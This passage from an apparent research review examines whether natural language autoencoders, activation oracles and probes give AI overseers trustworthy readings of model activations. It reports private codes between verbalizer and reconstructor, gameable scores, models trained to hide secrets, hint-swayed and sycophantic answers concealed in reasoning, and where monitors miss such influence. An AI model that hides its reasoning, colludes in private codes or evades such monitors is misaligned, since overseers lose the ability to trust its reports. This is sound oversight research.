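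Shirakawa and colleagues took features from each layer of VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier, and searched for a picture that would reproduce them. Adjusting the pixels directly gave recognisable results up to about the 11th layer. Adding a weak prior about the structure of images extended this to the 13th layer, and using a generator trained on natural photographs extended it to the 15th. The features came from the photographs themselves, so the deeper layers already contained the information that the direct pixel search failed to recover.

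A prior can't increase the amount of information, however. The decoder gets everything it has about this particular input from $h$, so

$$I(x; \hat{x}) \leq I(x; h)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The prior helps by ruling out unlikely readings of what $h$ does contain. It also adds details that are merely common, and repeated sampling doesn't always expose them: if nearly every beach photograph has a blue sky, nearly every sample will have one too, whether or not the activation encodes the colour of the sky. Swapping in the activation of a beach under a grey sky would show the difference.

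A decoder's prior helps most when the input is typical. If the goal is a recognisable picture of an ordinary scene, the common details the prior fills in will usually be right. But an overseer is looking for conversations in which the model is doing something unusual, and there the prior favours the ordinary explanation.

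## Whether successful reconstruction makes an explanation true

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has a possible safeguard against a verbalizer that writes whatever is likely. Its reconstructor has to rebuild the activation from the text, and a description of an ordinary conversation shouldn't be much help in rebuilding an unusual activation. If the safeguard works, overseers can trust a description that scores well. This is the sufficiency claim, and the argument for it has three steps:

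1. From the text alone, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation much more accurately than it could by guessing the average.
2. The text therefore carries information about the activation.
3. The statements in the text are therefore true.

The first step is a measurement, and a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.7 supports it. The second step follows, although the reconstructor also uses what it learned in training about which activations are common, so the text only has to narrow down the possibilities.

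The third step doesn't follow. A thermometer that always reads ten degrees too high carries complete information about the temperature, since anyone who knows about the fault can subtract ten, but every reading is false. Likewise, a text carries information if it varies with the activation in a way that the reconstructor has learned, even if the text is false when people read its words in their ordinary sense.

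### Identifying a state and describing what it does

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld find the same gap within single sentences in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They imagine a state described as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as being "the model deciding to soften bad news". The first half of the description identifies the state, because the reconstructor can use it to locate the activation roughly. The second half characterises the state by attributing a role to it.

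If the reconstructor gets everything it needs from the first half, three versions of the description receive the same score, even though they imply different effects of suppressing the state.

| Second half of the description | Score | Expected effect of suppressing the state |
|---|---|---|
| The model is deciding to soften bad news | Same | Bad news becomes blunter |
| Deleted | Same | None specified |
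| The model is estimating the reader's social class | Same | Guesses about class get worse |

In practice, characterising words may well shift the rebuilt activation. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the words then improve the score if they move the activation closer to its target, whether or not they are true.

They contrast this with an earlier Anthropic experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a feature for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The answer could have stayed the same, which would have refuted the explanation. A reconstruction score provides no such test of a claim about what a state does.

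An overseer can usually check identifying claims against the transcript, so an NLA is worth using mostly for its characterising claims, such as a claim about the motive for a false report.

### Swapping the words

Denamganaï proves more generally that no reconstruction score can show whether the words in a description have their ordinary meanings. Let $AV$ be the verbalizer and $AR$ the reconstructor. Let $\sigma$ be any one-to-one mapping from the set of all possible texts onto itself, with inverse $\sigma^{-1}$.

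Now build a second NLA. Whenever the old verbalizer would write $z$, the new one writes $\sigma(z)$. The new reconstructor undoes the replacement before doing what the old one did, so $AR'(z) = AR(\sigma^{-1}(z))$. For every description,

$$AR'(\sigma(z)) = AR(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(z))) = AR(z)$$

Both NLAs rebuild exactly the same activations, so they get the same score on squared error, FVE, and any other metric that depends only on the original and rebuilt activations.

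For example, suppose an activation is $+1$ when the model represents even numbers as earning a reward and $-1$ when it represents them as earning a penalty, and the two values are equally common. The second NLA swaps the words "reward" and "penalty".

| Activation | Ordinary NLA writes | It rebuilds | Swapped NLA writes | It rebuilds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | "reward" | $+1$ | "penalty" | $+1$ |
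| $-1$ | "penalty" | $-1$ | "reward" | $-1$ |

The ordinary NLA and the swapped NLA both have an FVE of 1, but an overseer who reads their descriptions is right every time with the ordinary one and wrong every time with the swapped one. If $\sigma$ were chosen at random, the descriptions would be random text and the FVE would still be 1. So for any FVE an overseer requires, some NLA will reach it and still mislead a person who reads its descriptions literally.

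The proof doesn't imply that training produces such NLAs. The full training objective penalizes drift from the warm start, so it would penalize a verbalizer that swapped its words. Denamganaï also allows that, among the NLAs people train, those with better reconstruction might tend to be more informative to a reader. But if "reward" does mean reward in a trained NLA, that is because of the warm start and the penalty, since swapping the words wouldn't change the reconstruction score.

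In one test for private meanings in trained NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French before reconstruction. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. This is good evidence against codes hidden in the exact wording or order. The test might not detect swapped meanings, because a reconstructor that treats "penalty" as reward might treat the French word the same way.

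Denamganaï instead had the reconstructor from a different NLA process the descriptions, since it couldn't have learned any conventions private to the original pair. For an NLA trained on Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor was no worse than the original at matching descriptions to accounts of the conversation. For one trained on Gemma-3-12B, the original did better when the accounts weren't reworded, so the Gemma NLA seems to have developed some private conventions.

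### Starting from false descriptions

If the warm start ties the words to their meanings, a warm start full of falsehoods should produce an NLA that reconstructs well but describes badly. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner that tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one NLA in the usual way, from Claude's descriptions of text snippets. For a second, they told Claude to make every statement in its descriptions false but still related to the text. For a notice about a workshop on Latin American textiles, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

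| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim counted as plausible if a language model judged it to be true of the text. By the end, the second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first but made only about a tenth as many plausible claims. This refutes the idea that successful reconstruction is enough to make an explanation true, at least for claims about the text. The usual NLA also gives reason for doubt, because reinforcement learning raised its FVE but cut its plausible claims by almost two thirds.

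The false claims may not have contributed to the reconstruction. Despite its instructions, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the snippet correctly, and an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which covers those words, reached an FVE of 0.67. A small true part may therefore account for most of the score, so the rest of the description could be wrong without lowering it much. Alternatively, the false details might vary with the real topic closely enough for the reconstructor to use them. Either way, the score is a poor guide to whether the whole description is true. The experiment used a small model, and larger ones may behave better.

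### Which claims are accurate

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, by having a language model extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the text. About 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% of claims naming an entity and 24% of claims about specific details. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a real Korean chronicle that the passage didn't mention. This NLA had a lower FVE (0.61) than Zhang and Turner's, but a much larger share of its claims were accurate. The two groups used different judges, so the comparison is rough.

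Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions were contradicted or unsupported by the input text. In one passage, a singer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". These wrong surnames may well have helped the reconstructor because they share letters with the real one.

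The same descriptions were informative enough that a language model given only a description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. Lek and colleagues also set a harder test with pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The descriptions became better at distinguishing such pairs early in training.

When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, errors rose along with the FVE. Their error index, which combines the share of unsupported claims with the number of writing defects, correlated with the FVE at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. For the Claude models, the rate of false claims had stayed roughly flat. If training for reconstruction made descriptions more accurate, we would expect errors to fall in both cases. But Lek and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if it isn't in the text, even if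 it correctly describes what the model was computing.

### Changing one claim at a time

A more direct way to find out what the score depends on is to change a single claim and reconstruct again. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, did this with the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. He first rescaled the cosine similarity between the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ and the original $h$, so that 0 is the level reached with mismatched activations and 1 is a perfect copy:

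$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{h}, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

A claim $c$ in a description $z$ counts as *grounded* if replacing it with a false alternative lowers this score by more than a threshold $\tau$:

$$\tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c}) > \tau$$

Suppose a description scores 0.84, and changing "a lease from 1998" to "a lease from 2003" lowers the score to 0.83. With a threshold of 0.05, that drop is too small for the date to count as grounded, because the reconstruction is about as good with the wrong year.

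The real descriptions scored 0.84 on average. Among 1,517 specific claims, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. Dingeto treats the roughly 2% figure as a lower bound, because the reconstructor responds weakly even to content that matters. In a related control, a reconstruction test identified a topic only 28% of the time, even though the activation definitely encoded it. If the claim-flipping test missed real dependence equally often, the corrected figure would be only about 8%.

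An ungrounded claim may still be true, but the result means that a good score is no evidence for most of the specific claims in a description, since the score would hardly have changed if they had been false. The reconstruction depended instead on the gist, since it survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations about three times less accurately than the gist, so the verbalizer often had little to base its details on.

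Dingeto tried to remedy this in two ways, both of which rewarded the verbalizer for grounded claims. Each raised the reward without increasing the share of grounded claims in a separate audit. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

### Private codes and an independent reconstructor

It is hard to establish exactly what an activation encodes when the text is real, so Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, made by filling the blanks in a template. Dingeto therefore knew exactly what every activation contained. These NLAs scored between 0.71 and 0.86 while confidently filling in every blank, whether or not the activation contained the answer.

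In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed *private codes*, meaning false wording on which the reconstruction depends. For example, the verbalizer might write "lantern" whenever the story contains a key, and the reconstructor might learn to rebuild a key from "lantern". That claim would be grounded but false. On the affected blanks, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by 30 to 80 percentage points. One code used a blank whose real value came later in the text than the activation. The activation couldn't have contained that value, and the NLA was using the word to carry other information.

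Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that hadn't been trained on any of the verbalizer's output. On blanks with private codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained grounded, so the independent reconstructor wasn't simply worse. The test is useful because an auditor can run it without knowing which claims are true, but it only exposes conventions private to one verbalizer and its reconstructor. Two reconstructors that had learned the same mistake from similar training data would both accept it.

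### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto concludes that the model under study has to change, rather than the NLA. His method, RECAP, attaches small linear predictors to the model during training and adds their error to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}}$$

The predictors have to recover chosen content, such as which words appeared recently, from the activation. This pushes the model to keep that content in a form that a probe can extract. Training the model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions isn't a substitute, because it erases whatever the reconstructions leave out.

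On the artificial texts, new probes recovered the chosen content perfectly after this training. New NLAs described it correctly almost every time and developed no private codes. The model's language loss barely rose. Results on Pythia-160M, a small real language model, were more mixed. With 64 chosen words, new probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the method. The share of words that a new verbalizer reported correctly rose from 6% to about 45%, but much of its false wording still affected the reconstruction.

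So on the real model, the method mainly helped probes. A developer must also choose the readable content in advance, which is a limitation that decoders were supposed to remove. Applying the method to a finished model requires further training, and the readable content fades within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning unless the predictors stay in place. This content may also have no effect on what the model does, since changing it in Pythia-160M hardly affected the model's behaviour.

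Dingeto also found that gaming the score can remove most of the penalty for a false claim, so the score is not a reliable test of truth when the source of the explanation has a reason to deceive. Probes for the chosen content were much harder to game.

### Good scores from random networks

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can also score well without showing what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They scored each feature's label by how well a language model could use it to tell where the feature was active.

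In many settings, the SAEs for random networks had label and reconstruction scores similar to those for trained networks, especially in the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random starting vector every time it appeared, and the label scores fell almost to chance. They suggest that a random network may preserve structure already present in the text. If a feature is active only on the word "Tuesday", the label "Tuesday" is correct whether or not the network has learned anything.

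The labels in this experiment could therefore be true without telling us anything about learned computation. The features did differ in a way the scores didn't measure. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random networks they mostly continued to respond to only one token or a few.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead, fixing either its directions or its pattern of active features at random values. These versions scored about the same as fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). The editing result shows that a method can pass an intervention benchmark without finding meaningful features, so success on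 such a benchmark is convincing only if a random alternative would fail it.

### Evidence in favour of the score

Defenders of NLAs can point to four findings. In one, Zhang and Turner added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every description in a warm start, and reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions, mentions fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. Descriptions have a length limit, so words that don't help the reconstructor take up space that more useful words could fill. Training therefore removes text unrelated to the activation. But a false sentence that varies with the activation can still help the reconstructor, so training need not remove it, and the false warm start produced many such sentences.

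Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed single claims from descriptions and found that losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one. Losing a false claim related to the text also hurt more than losing an unrelated one. This trend holds on average but is too noisy to judge any particular claim. Šekrst and Geld argue that we would expect this ordering if the reconstructor responded to closeness in meaning, since true claims are usually the closest. Every deleted claim was also about the text, not the model's reasoning.

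Repetition is more useful in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of a text and found that claims recurring at several positions were more likely to be true. An auditor can use this to filter out false claims that appear only once. But the same verbalizer writes all ten descriptions, so its systematic errors will recur too. The filter also doesn't use the reconstruction score.

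The strongest evidence comes from editing descriptions and steering the model with the result, as in the experiments that changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "reward" to "penalty". This test would reveal the problem with the swapped NLA, which writes "penalty" when the model's activation is $+1$. If we edit the word to "reward", the reconstructor returns $-1$, and steering with the difference pushes the model towards representing a penalty, so its behaviour changes in the opposite direction to the edit. In the real experiment, the behaviour changed as we would expect from the ordinary meaning of "penalty".

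So the reconstructor uses at least some words in roughly their ordinary sense. But the original state could still have been a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards a particular answer. Šekrst and Geld point out that the model might have responded to the added direction as it would to a new instruction in the prompt. And because the evidence comes from an intervention, it can't support the claim that reconstruction is enough.

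Šekrst and Geld propose making such checks routine. An auditor would edit a characterising clause and rebuild the activation. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, the score doesn't support the clause, and the auditor marks it as unverified. If it does change, the auditor steers the model with the difference and compares its behaviour with what the clause predicts. This would be easy for a rhyme, but for a hidden motive the auditor first has to work out what the model would do differently without that motive.

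### Changing what training rewards

Another approach is to give the verbalizer a better reward. Lek and colleagues show that the current one ignores some true and useful information as well as tolerating false claims. Let $H$ be the activation, scaled to length 1, and let $\mu(z)$ be the average of all the activations that would receive the description $z$. If the rebuilt activation $u$ must also have length 1, the smallest possible expected error is

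$$\min_{\|u\| = 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\|H - u\|^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\|\mu(z)\|$$

This depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose the activation points north, south, east or west with equal probability. With no description, the average is zero and the best possible error is 2. The description "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities, but east and west also average to zero, so the best possible error is still 2 and the verbalizer does no better by writing it.

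Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, "east or west" is now enough to identify east, so it earns a reward. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information, while unsupported claims increased less and the writing had fewer defects. But it still rewards text for predicting the activation, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that false wording can do that.

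In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reward truth directly. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps, then for 50 more in which a language model rewarded claims it could verify and penalised those it could show to be false. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which makes errors easier to avoid.

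Bazzani and Mossing also found that more reconstruction training can make descriptions less useful. In two of their tests, the descriptions had to indicate a book's period or a technique that fitted a mathematics problem. Scores on both rose for the first 100 steps and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that extended training replaces information useful to an auditor with information more useful for rebuilding the activation. Their truth reward can correct some of the remaining errors, but only in claims that a judge can check against the text.

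## Whether decoders give overseers more than probes or transcripts

An overseer already has the transcript, and a probe takes almost no compute to run. A decoder is worth the compute it takes only if it provides information that neither of them does. That depends on whether the overseer's question is about the conversation or about how the model processed it.

### The transcript ceiling

Let $T$ be the transcript up to some token, $h$ an activation at that token and $z$ a decoder's explanation of $h$. Suppose $y$ is the answer to a question that $T$ settles, such as whether the user is asking about a trademark. Denamganaï proves that

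$$I(y; z) \;\leq\; I(y; h) \;\leq\; I(y; T) = \mathrm{H}(y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another and $\mathrm{H}(y)$ is the uncertainty about $y$ beforehand. The equality holds because the transcript leaves no uncertainty about $y$. The inequalities hold because the model computes $h$ from $T$ and the decoder computes $z$ from $h$, and neither step can add information about the conversation. An ideal reader who has the transcript therefore learns nothing more about $y$ from the explanation.

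An activation can still reveal something new, because it depends on the model's weights as well as on the transcript. Suppose a developer trains one version of a model to keep the word "moon" secret and another to keep "ship" secret, and an overseer doesn't know which version is running. A user asks for a hint. The transcript up to that point is the same for both versions, so it contains no information about which word is secret. If the two versions represent the request differently, the activation contains the full 1 bit needed to identify the word. The activation oracles that identified secret words in modified models used this kind of information.

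Reading activations can help in practice because nobody can predict what a large model will do by inspecting its billions of weights, even though AI companies have them. In principle, the weights would be enough, since someone who could work out what they do with a prompt could calculate every activation and would learn nothing by looking at one.

The ceiling limits how much information an explanation can contain, but not how easily a reader can use it. A summary of a long contract contains no more information than the contract, but someone with five minutes to read may learn more from the summary.

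### Eliciting latent knowledge

To test a decoder on questions about a model's processing, we need to know the right answers. If the decoder describes the model as wanting to mislead a grader, nobody can observe what the model wants and compare it with the description. Finding out what a model knows or believes without an independent way to check is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out in 2021.

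Training a decoder on cases that people can check may not teach it to report the model's own state. On those cases, a decoder that writes what a careful reader would conclude from the transcript scores just as well as one that reports the state. Their answers differ only when the state contains information that the reader can't get from the transcript, and nobody can label those cases. Probes have the same difficulty because they also learn from labels.

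Denamganaï points out that an experiment that labels such claims as true or false has to either solve ELK or assume it away. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing only claims they can check against the transcript, or by using secrets trained into the model and controlled reruns.

### Telling a true account from a close false one

Denamganaï began with claims that can be checked against the transcript, using 96 real conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of its topic, its style, what the user did and what the assistant did. It then edited each account into up to eight rivals by changing one or two claims to something that didn't occur in the conversation, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright". Another check kept only the rivals that a judge rejected after reading the transcript.

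A monitor then ranked the accounts using only one kind of evidence, such as the transcript or a natural language autoencoder's (NLA's) explanation of one activation near the end. Its score is the share of rivals that it ranked below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5. But edited text can look edited, which lets a monitor find the true account without any evidence. Denamganaï therefore ran each monitor again with evidence from a different conversation, took that score as the floor, and reported

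$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

A language model reading the explanations for Qwen scored 0.615 with a floor of 0.563, so its gain was $0.052/0.437$, or 12%. In an easier version of the test, the wrong accounts were true accounts of other conversations. In a harder version, Denamganaï reworded the true account after creating the wrong ones, so that a monitor couldn't succeed by matching phrases. The table gives the gains for Qwen.

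| Monitor and its evidence | Finding the right conversation | Rejecting close rivals | Rejecting close rivals, true account reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, transcript | 95% | 99.7% | 92% |
| Language model, NLA explanation | 73% | 12% | 12.5% |
| NLA's reconstructor, NLA explanation | 58% | 18% | 2% |
| General-purpose linear probe, activation | 74% | 17% | 5% |

The monitors without the transcript could identify which conversation an account described, with gains of 58% to 74%, but could barely distinguish correct details from incorrect ones. The reconstructor turned the explanation and each account into activations and picked the closest match. Its gain almost vanished when the true account was reworded, so it had mostly matched phrasing. For Gemma, the language model gained about 25% from the explanations, twice as much as for Qwen but far less than it gained from the transcript.

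Denamganaï also asked an activation oracle, in general terms, to describe Gemma's activations, and the language model gained 19% from those descriptions. An oracle that could answer questions about each account might have done better.

The results were probably poor because an NLA's training compares each rebuilt activation with a single target. Nothing in training requires a description to rule out a similar but false account. The probe scored low because it had learned to predict a general numerical summary of the transcript, so its score doesn't show how well a probe trained on a specific detail would do.

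The transcript scored nearly perfectly partly because a judge reading the same transcript had selected the rivals. But even a small model that only checks whether one text implies another gained 63% from the transcript, more than three times the gain of any monitor without it.

An overseer has the transcript anyway, so these failures do no direct harm. Denamganaï argues that an NLA that gets checkable claims wrong has given us no reason to trust the rest of what it reports. That seems right, though an explanation could in principle omit details of the conversation and still describe how the model processed it.

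### When the reader misses what is in the text

A decoder can also help when the transcript contains enough information to answer a question but the reader is too weak to work out the answer. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to name the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. They chose these traits because a model can use them to predict the next word but has probably had little training in stating them. Qwen3-8B received either the document or NLA descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random points in the document. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of each question.

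The descriptions can't contain more information about the author than the document does, so the document must have contained clues that Qwen3-8B didn't use when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was even with the descriptions. An overseer of a small model would therefore do better to have a stronger model read the transcript. A company overseeing the strongest model in existence has no stronger model to use, but the company would also have to find facts that its model uses without being able to state them.

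Bazzani and Mossing also let the NLA read 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of earlier activations. These changes and the short period of truth training together improved most of their test results, including the accuracy of checkable claims, but not the results on blog authors' ages. Age was also the hardest trait for Opus 4.8 to infer from the text, so the activations may contain little information about it.

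### Whether a hint caused an answer

To test a claim about the model's processing, Denamganaï gave Qwen2.5-7B multiple-choice questions that it had to answer with a single letter. In one example, the right answer is A, but the model chooses B without a hint. When the prompt adds that a Stanford professor favours D, the model switches to D, so the hint caused the answer. In the control, the professor favours B and the model still chooses B. Both transcripts contain a hint naming a letter, followed by that letter. They can be told apart only by comparing them with the run without a hint, which no monitor had access to.

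The other hints were a block of metadata containing the answer, a grading function that the model was not supposed to see, and a claim that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. There were 388 cases for Qwen and 630 for Gemma. A monitor with knowledge of the subject could identify many controls just by checking whether the hint was correct, because the hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while control hints often pointed to the right one. Denamganaï therefore also scored the monitors on only the cases where the hint was wrong.

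A linear probe on the activations at the token just before the answer could often detect whether the hint had caused the answer. Its AUROC on the two sets of questions was 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. Monitors reading the NLA explanations of the same activations gained at most 8%, and none of the explanations at that token mentioned a hint. A language model reading the transcript gained 17% for Qwen and 4% for Gemma when the hints were wrong, perhaps by estimating how tempting each hint was.

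The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because it was trained on examples of this exact question and Denamganaï chose the token because the probe did best there out of nine positions. Explanations of the activation at the end of the hint described the hint whether or not it later changed the answer. An auditor who read them would learn that the model had processed a hint, which the transcript already shows. The probe's scores are also too low for an alarm on individual cases.

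Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, found a similar gap with opinions. Two models answered survey questions with and without pressure, such as a user's stated preference or a claim that most people had chosen a certain option. Sood counted an answer as swayed if it changed to the suggested option. A simple classifier trained on the words in the NLA descriptions recovered the model's answers to the survey questions with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The table shows how well different kinds of evidence predicted whether one of the models, Qwen, had been swayed.

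| Kind of pressure | NLA description | The model's answer alone | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's stated preference | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Claim about what most people chose | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

The descriptions were no better than the answer itself. They scored much higher on a second dataset (0.83 to 0.92), but that dataset had only 32 distinct claims, and pressure changed nearly half of the answers, so Sood considers it an easier test.

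Sood then added a sentence to each description stating whether the pressure had changed the answer. A true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than a false one, which suggests that training never rewarded the verbalizer for including this fact. As with the hints, Sood warns that the probe had an advantage because it was trained on this one question. The experiment shows that the activation contained the information, but it doesn't show that probes are better monitors in general.

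Sood also found that language models can be unreliable at grading descriptions. Even when a unique word appeared in every description of a swayed answer and in no others, the judge picked the right description from a pair only 43% of the time for one NLA and 70.5% for the other. Guessing would give 50%. A judge that finds nothing may therefore have missed something. Denamganaï's judges passed a similar check with a planted signal, so the low scores they gave are more likely to reflect the explanations themselves.

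In Bazzani and Mossing's own test with misleading hints, neither giving the NLA more layers nor training it beyond the first 100 steps improved the results. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. The probes in the other two experiments show that some activations do contain this information, but an NLA's training may not reward putting it into words.

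### Reasoning that never reaches the transcript

An auditor can ask an activation oracle whether a hint mattered, but can't ask an NLA. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested released oracles for Qwen3 models on questions of this kind. An oracle trains mostly by predicting words near an activation, so it can recover the nearby text and answer from that, as anyone reading that text could. The paper calls this *text inversion*. On three tasks where text inversion can't help, the oracles scored at or near chance.

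- In one task, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. It gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was.
- In another, the model had changed its answer to please the user and then justified it without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably distinguish this reasoning from reasoning that the user had not influenced.
- The third used logic puzzles with a key fact missing. The oracle couldn't identify what the model was confused about.

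The third task shows the failure most clearly. The researchers took neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that the model had written for both complete and incomplete puzzles. Although the activations for the same phrase differed between the two kinds of puzzle, the oracle gave the same verdict on both in 53 of 54 cases.

When the researchers steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracles did detect the change before it appeared in the model's writing. Steering alters the activations directly, so the transcript can't show it until the words change. But this test resembled the oracles' training more than the other three did.

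NLAs have had similar difficulty with mathematics. A model can often solve an easy problem in a single pass through its layers, without writing any steps, and overseers would like to read this unwritten reasoning. Researchers looked for it in NLA descriptions for three open models, at the last token before the answer. Gemma-3-27B answered 45 of the 123 easiest problems correctly, and the description mentioned the answer in 84% of those 45 cases. But only 16% of the descriptions before correct answers contained anything like a chain of reasoning, as did just one of the 78 before wrong answers.

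We would expect roughly this result if the verbalizer guessed the problem and the answer and then made up steps to connect them, since it is easier to make up a plausible route to a right answer than to a wrong one. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent descriptions from the problem text, without giving it the activation. The reconstructor rebuilt the activation about as well from the best of ten invented descriptions as from the real one. However, the low figures don't prove that NLAs miss reasoning, because the models may have guessed many of the answers.

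### Predicting what an edited prompt would do

The tests with hints use a cue that the researchers planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that arose without a planted cue. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining code that included a function with parameters named "max" and "min", and it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30, so the names had misled it.

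They collected such cases automatically.

1. The model under study answered thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, 30 times each.
2. A second language model read the answers and flagged unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent made 10 to 15 edits to each prompt and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each one.
4. The researchers turned some of the edits into claims that a given edit would change the behaviour. A claim was true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had changed it by at most 15.

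Claude Opus 4.8 then read each transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also query an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of the tools improved Opus's predictions on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. The AUROC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. The result was the same for a second model and with predictors from OpenAI and Google. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night looking for better prompts and settings for the tools, but it didn't find any.

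The tools changed individual predictions, but helpful and misleading outputs cancelled out. The outputs nearly always described both the feature that the edit targeted, such as the parameter names, and the behaviour, such as the misstated range, but rarely connected them. The NLA's outputs included the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims whose edits changed the behaviour. This agrees with Sood's finding on pressure and answers.

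The same kinds of tool had helped with models that researchers had trained to hide something. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the relevant concept is already in the prompt. A secret word or trained-in motive appears in the descriptions but nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. An ordinary mistake usually comes from something in the prompt, so the relevant concept is one of many that belong there. This explanation fits Denamganaï's argument that activations can add to the transcript by reflecting the weights.

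Karvonen and colleagues also question how much NLAs helped in the case of the Russian replies, where NLA descriptions had led a team to faulty training data. They told two older Claude models, both trained before the NLA paper appeared, about the behaviour but not its cause. Each model listed five possible causes in each of ten trials. Opus 4.1 had the right cause among its first three guesses in all ten trials, and Opus 4.5 did in six.

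That weakens the best example of a decoder finding something nobody had thought to look for. But the researchers already knew the cause when they wrote the description, which makes it easier to include the details that matter. A list of guesses also has to be narrowed down, and the NLA descriptions gave the team evidence for one guess.

The test also covers only questions that an overseer could answer without a decoder, since anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens for about two dollars per investigation. Decoders would be most useful for questions that no clean edit can answer, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on the easier questions as a bad sign for the harder ones. Another limit is that they didn't compare decoders with probes, because each claim would have needed its own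 probe.

They had more success training models on the results of the edits, without access to activations. Two Qwen models learned to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8. But when the team trained two small models on the same data about one of them, the other predicted that model's behaviour just as well as the model itself did, whichever of the two the data described. The models therefore seem to have learned from the examples rather than from private knowledge of their own states.

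### Choosing a method

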